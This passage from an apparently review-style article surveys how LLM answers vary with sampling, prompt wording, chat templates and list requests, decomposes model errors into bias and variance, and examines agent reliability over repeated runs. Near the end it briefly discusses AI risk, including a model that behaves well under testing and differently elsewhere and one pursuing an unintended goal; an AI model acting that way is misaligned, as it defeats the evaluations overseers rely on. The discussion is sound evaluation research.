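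Voting does not remove the variation completely. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) reports that adding 16 more samples to a vote of 16 changed the winning answer for 33 of 201 selected questions. Questions where the top two answers had been close provided most of the corrections, but also carried the greatest risk of replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. A narrow margin therefore shows where more sampling may change the result, but not whether the change will be an improvement.

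## Prompt wording, format and requests for several answers

Repeating one prompt cannot show how much an answer depends on the way someone happened to phrase it. Suppose several prompts ask the same question in different words, and let p_w be the probability of a correct answer with wording w. For someone who picks a wording at random and samples one answer, the law of total variance gives

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p_w(1 − p_w)] + Var(p_w)

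where p̄ is the average of p_w over the wordings. E[p_w(1 − p_w)] is the spread within a prompt, and Var(p_w) is the spread between prompts. Two models can have the same total variance and divide it in opposite ways, as with these two wordings of one question:

| | Success rate, wording 1 | Success rate, wording 2 | Variance within a prompt | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
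| Model D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Model C would appear perfectly reliable in a test that repeats wording 1, although half of its users might get a wrong answer every time. Model D's answer changes from run to run, but rephrasing the question doesn't change its chance of answering correctly.

Something close to model C's pattern occurs in practice. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, running each prompt ten times. Repeated runs of one prompt gave nearly identical lists. Riasat then compared the lists from two similar prompts by dividing the number of shared genes by the number of distinct genes across both lists. The result was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3, which correspond to 20, 17 and 3 shared genes. One prompt put more emphasis on statistical significance and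 the other on effect size, so Gemini may partly have been responding to a real difference in the request. Claude's perfect score also doesn't show that its answers were correct. In another ranking task, it named 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

### Large effects on single questions, small effects on averages

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether politeness matters. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per prompt, at temperature zero. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Compared with "I order you", "Please" raised GPT-4o's success rate on one question by 61 percentage points and lowered it on another by 63. If the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 25 points on any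 of the 198 questions, so the largest effects are real.

Over the whole dataset, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 runs was the same with both prompts. The shares it answered correctly in at least 90% or 51% of runs differed by at most 4 percentage points, and these differences were not significant. The only significant difference was in GPT-4o-mini, which answered 6.6 percentage points more of the questions correctly in a majority of runs when the prompt said "Please". A benchmark average can therefore stay almost the same across wordings while many individual answers change. To detect those changes, a researcher has to average the absolute change on each question.

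Meincke and colleagues found a more systematic effect when they removed the formatting instruction from the baseline prompt. The prompt had ended with an instruction to reply in the form "The correct answer is" followed by the answer. The table shows how removing it changed the share of questions that passed each threshold.

| Threshold | GPT-4o (points) | GPT-4o-mini (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all 100 runs | −8.6 | −12.1 |
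| Right in at least 90 | −5.6 (not significant) | −10.1 |
| Right in at least 51 | −1.5 (not significant) | +1.5 (not significant) |

The instruction made correct answers more consistent but did not change how many questions the model got right in most of its runs. Occasional unreadable replies could explain why there were fewer perfect scores without the instruction, but not why GPT-4o-mini's score also fell at the 90% threshold. A likelier cause is that the model wrote out more reasoning without the instruction, which gave its answers more chances to diverge.

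The polite and commanding prompts also produced fewer perfect scores than the baseline, by 7.1 points each for GPT-4o. According to the summary page, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, both prompts kept the formatting instruction. If so, replacing the baseline's opening, "What is the correct answer to this question", was enough to make the model less consistent.

Popular prompting techniques have also failed to raise average performance in replications. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025) tested six techniques on models from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus and found almost no statistically significant differences. The techniques included asking the model to work step by step, telling it that it is an expert, and adding emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career".

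An earlier version of the study, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), reports detailed results for five techniques on 750 hand-checked questions. Across all models and benchmarks, the expert role and the emotional appeals each added about one point, which was not significant, and step-by-step prompts added nothing. Repeating the question helped significantly, but only in the two Llama 3 models.

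These null results are stronger for the overall averages than for any single benchmark. Each benchmark had only 150 questions, and one gain of 8.7 points was not significant. Vaugrante and colleagues also analyzed the two conditions as if they had used different questions, which makes the test less sensitive than comparing results question by question. They report only accuracy, so a technique that helped on some questions and hurt on equally many others would appear to have no effect.

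### Formatting sensitivity and answer scoring

Early work found much larger effects on average accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only a prompt's formatting, such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after "Answer", and whether options were labelled with letters or numbers. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, with LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models and instruction-tuned models still showed substantial gaps. The best format for one model was often not the best for another, so changing the format could reverse the ranking of two models.

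Some of this sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first took the option to which Gemma-2 gave the highest probability as its answer. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model instead judged whether Gemma-2's written replies matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On the MATH benchmark, where the scoring program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression, its scores were about as stable across templates as those from the language model judge.

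Hua and colleagues conclude that unsuitable scoring may explain more of the reported sensitivity than weaknesses in the models do. This is convincing for averages, but individual answers still changed in their own results. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates, and reached the same verdict under every template for only 52% of the questions. The researchers used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause these changes. Rankings of the four open models on that benchmark also still varied between templates. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.15 with the original scoring to 0.50 with the judge, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

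The wording of the answer options can distort scores too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes scoring each option by the most probable of several paraphrases, not just its original wording. This narrowed the gap between the English and Spanish scores of four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, so some of that gap came from phrasing rather than knowledge.

When a language model acts as the judge, the wording of its prompt may also affect its judgments. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of judges' prompts, including length, choice of verb and the layout of the criteria. None consistently increased agreement between different models judging the same items. Hua and colleagues reduced the risk from the judge's wording by comparing their judge with human annotators and, on ARC-Challenge, with a second model.

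It is hard to tell whether newer models are less sensitive to wording, because none of these studies tested several generations of models on the same prompts and scoring. Two recent checks had mixed results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had a model rewrite dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. After two other models checked that the meaning was unchanged, 262 pairs of prompts remained. The rewrites did not reliably change how often any of the four models tested put the living being first. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) used models to imitate participants in behavioural experiments. Paraphrasing the instructions changed a model's score by up to 13.3 points, but changing the design of the simulated participant had a larger effect in every case. Both checks report averages, which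 could hide changes on individual items that cancel out.

### How chat templates reduce variety

Before a message reaches a chatbot's model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of special markers that users usually don't see. The markers show who is speaking and where the answer should begin. Instruction-tuned models are trained on text with these markers throughout their fine-tuning.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with the full template and as plain text, sampling at a temperature of 1. The nine tasks included answering questions, completing stories and recommending books. Plain text gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between endings to the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38.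 In another test, removing the template broadened the response to a request for random news headlines, from mostly science news to a range that also included sport, health and politics.

The template's dialogue layout matters more than its exact markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones restored little variety, and plain-text labels for the user and the assistant still gave less varied output than the instruction alone. With the template, entropy was lower from the first steps of the answer, and raising the temperature added less variety than it did without the template.

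The weights were the same in both conditions, so the chat template must trigger part of the narrowing that post-trained models learned in training. The main branching factor experiment gave a chat template only to the post-trained models, so its results reflect what most users experience but overstate how much training narrowed the models' range across all possible inputs.

Removing the template can make answers worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template and then tested it with and without one. Without the template, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39% to 24%, and its score on following instructions about the form of an answer fell from 31% to 16%, but its score on HumanEval rose from 16% to 30%. A reward model also rated the answers written with the template higher. Some of the added variety may therefore come from worse answers, which the diversity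 scores do not exclude.

The loss on GSM8K seems to come from a mismatch between the training and test prompts, since a version that Yun and colleagues trained and tested on plain instructions scored 44%. That version also gave more varied answers than the template version on eight of the nine tasks, though the gain was small on two of the three story tasks.

With the template in place, instructing the model to be diverse was an unreliable substitute for plain text. It raised the embedding distance for short stories only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for plain text. It made travel recommendations more varied than plain text did, but it reduced the entropy of book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

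### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A more specific request can increase the variety of outputs much more. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for several answers and their probabilities at once, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Even if a model gives the same joke every time it is asked for one, its most likely reply to a request for five contains five different jokes.

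The method follows from their explanation of why preference training reduces variety. They suggest that human raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. If π₀(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, the reward becomes

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

where R_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty of strength β gives

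G(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The bias raises the odds between two equally good answers to the power γ, when they would otherwise stay the same. If α is twice β, γ is 3, and odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 3.4 to 1. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality. But α may partly reflect real quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical. α also measures probability per token,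 so it cannot be used directly in the formula for whole answers.

Typicality bias cannot be the only cause of lost variety. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference ratings, caused much of the narrowing in the Olmo models, and the automatic checks in RLVR do not reward text for being familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge in place of a human rater.

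The main experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* compared 30 answers per prompt from each method, on 100 prompts per task. The table shows the average embedding distance across models, as a percentage.

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

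Verbalized sampling, which asks for a list of answers with probabilities, increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with single requests. A plain request for five answers produced 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters scored pairs of jokes 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The abstract reports no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Both list methods somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, but less in larger models, where asking for reasoning before the list avoided the loss.

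Later tests suggest that asking for a plain list may be enough. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking for all valid answers in a single prompt gave more diverse sets than asking for one or two at a time. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that simply asking for a list often produced more variety than any earlier method they tried, including verbalized sampling. They suggest that their results differ from the original ones because they tuned the length of the lists and generated up to 512 answers per prompt.

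The probabilities a model states are also a poor guide to what it will do when asked for one answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B chose destinations for air travellers. Its repeated single choices were nearly all the same, but when it wrote out a distribution, it assigned probability to many destinations. The paper interprets the single choices as the model's best guess and the distribution as its beliefs about travellers. The written distribution may be preferable for simulating a population, but measuring run-to-run variation requires repeated runs.

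Variety within a list also differs from variety between runs. Two people who each ask for five jokes may receive the same five. A deterministic system using greedy decoding returns the same list on every run, and Geng and colleagues found that list methods lost much of their variety under greedy decoding.

### Taking the randomness from outside the model

Geng and colleagues avoid this limit by drawing random numbers outside the model. For a story, the model first decides which choices will shape it, such as the setting and the main character. It lists options for the first choice, and a random number generator picks one. This repeats for each remaining choice, with the model listing only options that fit what has already been picked. The model then writes the story from the completed plan.

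Using a random number generator to choose from the model's own lists gave Claude Opus 4.8 a Vendi score 7.1 times that of ordinary sampling, with 256 answers per prompt on open-ended chat requests. The score included only answers with more than 95% of the average quality of ordinary ones. In a smaller test, letting the model choose from the lists itself lowered the score from 10.6 to 5.3, because it tended to pick options near the middle.

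The method makes the system's output more varied without making the model itself less predictable. Each set of random choices creates a different prompt, and the model can respond to each prompt in nearly the same way every time. The method produced varied answers even under greedy decoding. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, models that followed instructions better gave more varied output with this method, but less varied output with ordinary sampling for chat and image descriptions.

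Prompting does not recover all the variety that post-training removes. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some layers of post-trained models to their state before post-training. The restored models gave more varied answers than the unmodified ones, even when both were prompted with verbalized sampling.

### Which kind of spread a prompt changes

The prompting techniques that Vaugrante and colleagues tested have little demonstrated effect on the average, and their effect on the spread within a prompt or between prompts is unknown. Formatting instructions and chat templates narrow the spread within a prompt. Asking for a list adds variety within a reply, while making random choices outside the model adds variety between replies. Politeness most clearly affects the spread between prompts on individual questions. A company that sends every request through one fixed prompt can measure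 the average and the spread within that prompt and largely ignore rephrasing. Rephrasing matters more for a public chatbot, because its users choose their own wording.

The two kinds of spread also need different remedies. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly with three of five wordings and always incorrectly with the other two. Picking one wording at random and taking a majority vote over five runs gives the right answer 60% of the time, the same as a single run. A majority vote over five runs, one with each wording, is always right. If only two of the wordings worked and the other three led to the same mistake, that vote would always be wrong.

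## How much of a model's error is random

Repeating a question helps when a model's mistakes differ from run to run, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. In statistics, bias is the part of the error that repeats across runs, and variance is the part that changes. A training method or prompt can lower a model's error by reducing either part.

### Bias and variance for one fixed model

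The classical bias-variance decomposition describes a training method. Researchers train the same kind of model many times, with different random seeds or samples of data. Bias is the error of the models' average prediction, and variance measures how far individual models scatter around that average. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead sample one trained model repeatedly. If one training run leaves a model with a misconception that other runs avoid, the classical analysis counts the resulting errors as variance, but their analysis counts them as bias because the model repeats them.

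The simplest version scores a run 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, the average squared distance from a perfect score is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance of the outcome. Hägele and colleagues use this version for programming tasks, where they score each automated test separately.

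For multiple-choice questions, their main measure is cross-entropy. Let f[c] be the probability that one sample assigns to option c, and let y[c] be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The error of one sample is

CE(y, f) = −Σ y[c] ln f[c]

which is −ln of the probability on the correct option. Averaged over samples, it splits into

E[CE(y, f)] = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

The first term takes the place of the squared bias, and the second is the variance. The central prediction f̄ is a geometric mean, found by averaging ln f[c] over the samples for each option, taking the exponential, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

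Suppose a question has two options, and two samples give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their errors are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The central prediction gives the correct option a probability of 0.75, so the bias term is −ln 0.75, or 0.288. The remaining 0.112, or 28% of the average error, is variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, calculated over a whole set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. It is 0% if the model always repeats its errors and 100% if all of its error comes from variance. Because it is a ratio, it can be high for a model that varies little. A model with an error of 0.40 and a variance of 0.10 has an error-incoherence of 25%, while a model with an error of 0.05 and a variance of 0.04 has an error-incoherence of 80%, even though its variance is less than half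 as large.

Error-incoherence also depends on accuracy. When answers are scored as right or wrong, it equals average accuracy multiplied by the share of total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same question. If training raised a model's success rate from 0.7 to 0.9 on every question, its variance would fall, but its error-incoherence would rise from 70% to 90%.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) show in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that when each sample is a single letter, as in the tests of open-weight models, the ratio for a question is close to the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong samples. A model that is right in eight of nine samples scores 1. One that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine scores 0.125, although both depart from their usual answer equally often. The score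 of 1 fairly describes the first model's errors, since its only mistake is a stray one, but it would be a poor measure of the model's consistency.

### Errors on long chains of reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning. The tasks were GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench Verified, and a set of questions about safety-relevant behaviour, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective. They usually collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of solved examples before each question and collected three samples with each set, so the variance on those two benchmarks includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling.

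The researchers grouped questions by the models' average reasoning length and calculated error-incoherence for each group. In every setting, errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. For safety questions without answer options, where bias can't be calculated, the embeddings of the answers also generally varied more when the reasoning was longer.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the GPQA samples for each question at that question's median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, but similar accuracy. Splitting SWE-bench runs by their number of actions gave the same result.

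The split still does not show that longer reasoning makes errors more random. The blog post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model writes it. Suppose two of ten samples are right in each half. If the other eight in the short half all give the same wrong option, the ratio is 2/8, or 25%. If the wrong samples in the long half split four, two and two over three options, the ratio is 6/8, or 75%. Accuracy is the same in both halves, and the difference in the ratio may come from the question. Uncertainty could also cause the extra length, if a model writes more in runs where its answer is already uncertain.

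Researchers set the reasoning budget, but not the natural length of a chain, so comparing budgets on the same questions can support a causal claim. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect on error-incoherence was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long chains, and for most models it went in the opposite direction. Developers do not publish how their budgets work, so the comparison shows the effect of the setting, not necessarily of length itself. An unusually long chain is a reason to expect an answer to be less repeatable, but these results give no reason to lower the budget.

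### Errors of larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Both bias and variance fell with size, but bias fell faster on the hardest questions. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

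Graham and colleagues argue that the way the ratio is defined could be enough to produce this rise. Questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way add to the total error but not to the variance, so when a larger model learns to solve them, the ratio rises even if the model's answers have become more stable. The following example uses 100 questions and the approximation for single-letter answers.

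| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always wrong in the same way | 40 | 10 |
| Other questions, and how often each is right | 60, at 80% | 90, at 90% |
| Samples that differ from the usual answer | 12% | 9% |
| Wrong samples | 52% | 19% |
| Error-incoherence | 23% | 47% |

Graham and colleagues then reanalyzed the original data with four other measures: the entropy of the answers, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample differs from the most common answer, and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families. The same was true on GPQA.

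These measures have the opposite problem. Most of them tend to fall as accuracy approaches 100%, so they do not show that larger models are steadier than their accuracy implies. The two sets of results are compatible. The larger models gave more repeatable answers overall, but in two of the three families, random slips made up a larger share of the errors they still made on hard questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. But the networks used greedy decoding, and the variance came from 4,096 starting points. This is variation between tasks, so the experiment has little bearing on whether a model repeats its answer to the same prompt.

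### How much averaging can remove

If samples are independent, averaging k of them divides the variance by k and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini. They averaged the probabilities from up to 32 samples at a time and compared ten such averages. Variance fell as 1/k and bias measured by squared error stayed flat, so error-incoherence fell.

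Applied to the two models in the earlier example, this calculation shows what the ratio is useful for.

| Squared bias | Variance | Error of one sample | Error-incoherence | Error after averaging ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.014 |

Averaging removes less than a quarter of the first model's error and almost three quarters of the second's. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent cannot average its actions this way once it has deleted a file or sent a payment.

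Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a more general formula for estimates that may share errors. If each has bias μ and variance V, and the errors of any two have correlation γ, the mean squared error of the average is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

The middle term does not shrink as more estimates are added. With V = 0.10 and γ = 0.3, for example, an error of 0.03 remains on top of the squared bias. Independent samples from one model and one prompt have γ = 0, and any error they share is already in μ. The correlation matters when pooling different people, prompts or models that tend to make similar errors.

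Amin and colleagues asked models and people to estimate what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. Averaging several people's estimates improved accuracy quickly at first, but averaging several samples from one model helped only a little because the samples were close together.

Averaging also removes only the variation that the samples contain. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) asked models the same moral questions in several forms. Repeated sampling accounted for a median of 9.8% of the variance across forms, and the rest came from the form of the question. At a temperature of 1, 40% of the repeated combinations of item and form gave identical answers every time. More generally, Messing explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that averaging over questions, prompt variants and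 repeats reduces their random effects, but the effects of the chosen model, temperature and scoring method remain until a researcher varies those as well.

Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express this condition as a margin that must be above zero:

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

where κ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. If p is 0.4 and half of the wrong answers agree, Δ is 0.1 and more votes help. If 80% of them agree, Δ is −0.08 and more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Sampling the same model again changes neither p nor κ.

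Shen and Yao measured κ on questions where a vote over 20 samples had failed. For many of these questions, every wrong sample gave the same answer, and the concentration was higher in larger and reasoning-oriented models. This result and the finding that larger models' errors are more random on hard questions can both hold, because they cover different sets of errors. Shen and Yao looked only at failed votes, where some wrong answer must have been common enough to win. Error-incoherence also counts stray errors on questions where the right answer wins. A larger model can therefore have a larger share of stray errors overall and still give the same wrong answer repeatedly when the vote fails.

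Reasoning does not always correct a model's initial error. When Qwen3-8B first answered wrongly without reasoning, it gave the same wrong answer after a full chain of thought in 26% of cases on MMLU-Pro and 62% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Shen and Yao therefore consult three other models when a model's answer changes partway through its reasoning. This raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's accuracy from 59% to 66% on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several texts. Two of the three helpers were Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, so part of the gain may come from using stronger models rather than from combining models whose errors are independent.

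### What random errors imply about danger

Hägele and colleagues chose their measure because of a question about AI risk. A system with mostly biased errors might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, whereas one with mostly random errors would cause something more like industrial accidents. They read their results as evidence that failures on long, complex tasks will tend to resemble industrial accidents.

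*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a blog post by RobertM, argues that the ratio reveals little about danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of about 99.9%, which does not show whether its rare failures are harmful. A broken program that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also distinguishes a lack of ability from a tendency to pursue the wrong thing, both of which appear as bias. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a physics question usually just doesn't know the right one.

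The researchers replied that a model with little bias is still safer, because it would not pursue an unintended goal consistently from one run to the next unless training had rewarded that goal. This is a fair answer for situations that the tests cover, but not for a model that behaves well under testing and differently elsewhere, since such a model would show neither bias nor random error during the tests.

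A separate objection is that the published ratio doesn't distinguish between failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an early instruction during a long task, act without looking up something it could have checked, or resolve a conflict between two instructions differently each time. All three can produce variance, but they need different remedies. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would test for the first cause, and prompting the agent to gather information would test for the second.

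RobertM's complaint about model size is mostly about emphasis. The abstract highlights settings where larger models are more incoherent, but for Gemma 3 the ratio fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups. The accompanying blog post made stronger claims than the paper, with headings such as "This shifts alignment priorities". Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. In one reply, they conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They then revised the post, which now refers to "error incoherence", describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent, and calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures. The revised post also acknowledges that bias can be measured only where there is a well-defined target, which excludes most open-ended goals. It keeps the claim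 about longer reasoning and describes it as their most robust finding.

### Newer models and the effect of post-training

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025. Later tests of 2026 models measure related quantities but don't repeat the comparison by reasoning length. For the auditing benchmark FinancialAuditBench, dividing the within-question variance by the average failure rate, both calculated from the success rates given earlier, gives a ratio of about 29% for Claude Opus 5.5, 27% for GPT-6 Astra, 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the error on these tasks is therefore repeated failure, even for the best model. The ratio is highest for the most accurate model and lowest for the least accurate, which again illustrates how much it depends on accuracy.

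Graham and colleagues tested whether models contradict themselves. They put 175 short questions to 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, and sampled 20 answers to each question from each model. They chose questions with clear-cut answers or high stakes, so a change of position was unlikely to come from ambiguity or indifference. Another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The 20 answers contained an average of 1.06 effective positions, and all took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. This is good evidence that current models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. However, reasoning was switched off or set to low effort, so the study did not test long reasoning, and developers probably trained their models on similar questions.

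There is less evidence on post-training. Amin and colleagues compared the Ministral 3 models before and after post-training on their task of estimating group opinions. Post-training cut the variance by about a factor of ten, while the absolute bias generally rose. If a model began with equal amounts of squared bias and variance, that reduction alone would lower the random share of its error from 50% to 9%, leaving little for averaging to remove. They also found that reasoning could make the estimates worse by increasing bias, because models shifted from predicting how a group would judge a comment to applying a fixed standard of toxicity.

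Further training can also make a model less consistent. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 after supervised fine-tuning on narrow and mostly harmful data. The original model described itself consistently in 20 samples, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Across all the questions, that version held about 2.4 effective positions. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94% to 78%, so general damage may explain part of the change. But versions trained on politically slanted economics answers lost no accuracy on that benchmark and still contradicted themselves more than the original. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data made the economics versions as consistent as the original. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can therefore leave a model switching between its old and new behaviour.

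## Consistency of agents and of safety behaviour over repeated runs

An error rate that hardly matters for single answers can make an agent unreliable, because an agent takes many steps to finish a task and one wrong step can spoil the result. To handle a refund, for example, it may have to look up the order, check the refund policy and issue the refund. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. It would succeed in all of five runs only 37% of the time.

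### When errors do not simply multiply

The calculation needs the probability that a step succeeds when all earlier steps have succeeded. An average over all recorded steps may be lower, because it also counts mistakes that follow from earlier ones. Errors can also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on 90% of its tasks, and on the rest each step succeeds with probability 0.9. The average step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent completes 91% of its tasks. Recovery also raises the completion rate. If the agent in the first example noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, it would complete about 90% of its tasks.

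Failures are not independent between agents either. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Whether multiplying gives too low or too high a figure depends on how the agents work together. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time and always fail together, so the pair also succeeds 90% of the time. If both must succeed, assuming independence gives 81%, which is too low. If the second is only a backup for the first, assuming independence gives 99%, which is too high. A second copy of the same model may therefore protect a system much less than the calculation suggests.

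Results from real agents show this clustering. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early test on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers by looking up database records and making changes such as refunds and cancellations. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% in all eight. *Beyond pass@1* also points out that a popular measure of progress, the length of task at which a model succeeds half of the time, does not capture how success varies between runs either.

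Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a deployed agent that searches product documentation and answers from the pages it finds. Over ten runs of each of 739 questions, the agent found the correct page at least once for 69.4% of the questions and every time for 50.9%. It therefore found the page in some runs but not others for about 137 questions. Two runs most often diverged at retrieval (43.9%), and the number of searches launched at the first retrieval step accounted for 20.1% of the divergent pairs. The agent never found the correct page for about 226 questions, so improving its search method could help with more questions than making its search more consistent.

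Agents can also use the same tools in repeated runs but give them different inputs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that agents scored 0.87 on average for choosing the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. A log that lists only the tools would not show that two runs issued refunds for different amounts.

### Fifteen models on two agent benchmarks

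Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models were tested on GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, but an earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

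| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Response to rephrasing | Five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o | Large differences between models |
| Response to faults | Tool, login and connection errors, injected with probability 0.2 | Little loss of accuracy in most models |
| Response to a changed environment | New names and data formats in the tools | Little loss of accuracy in most models |
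| Confidence | The agent's own rating from 0 to 100 after each task | Better calibrated in newer models |

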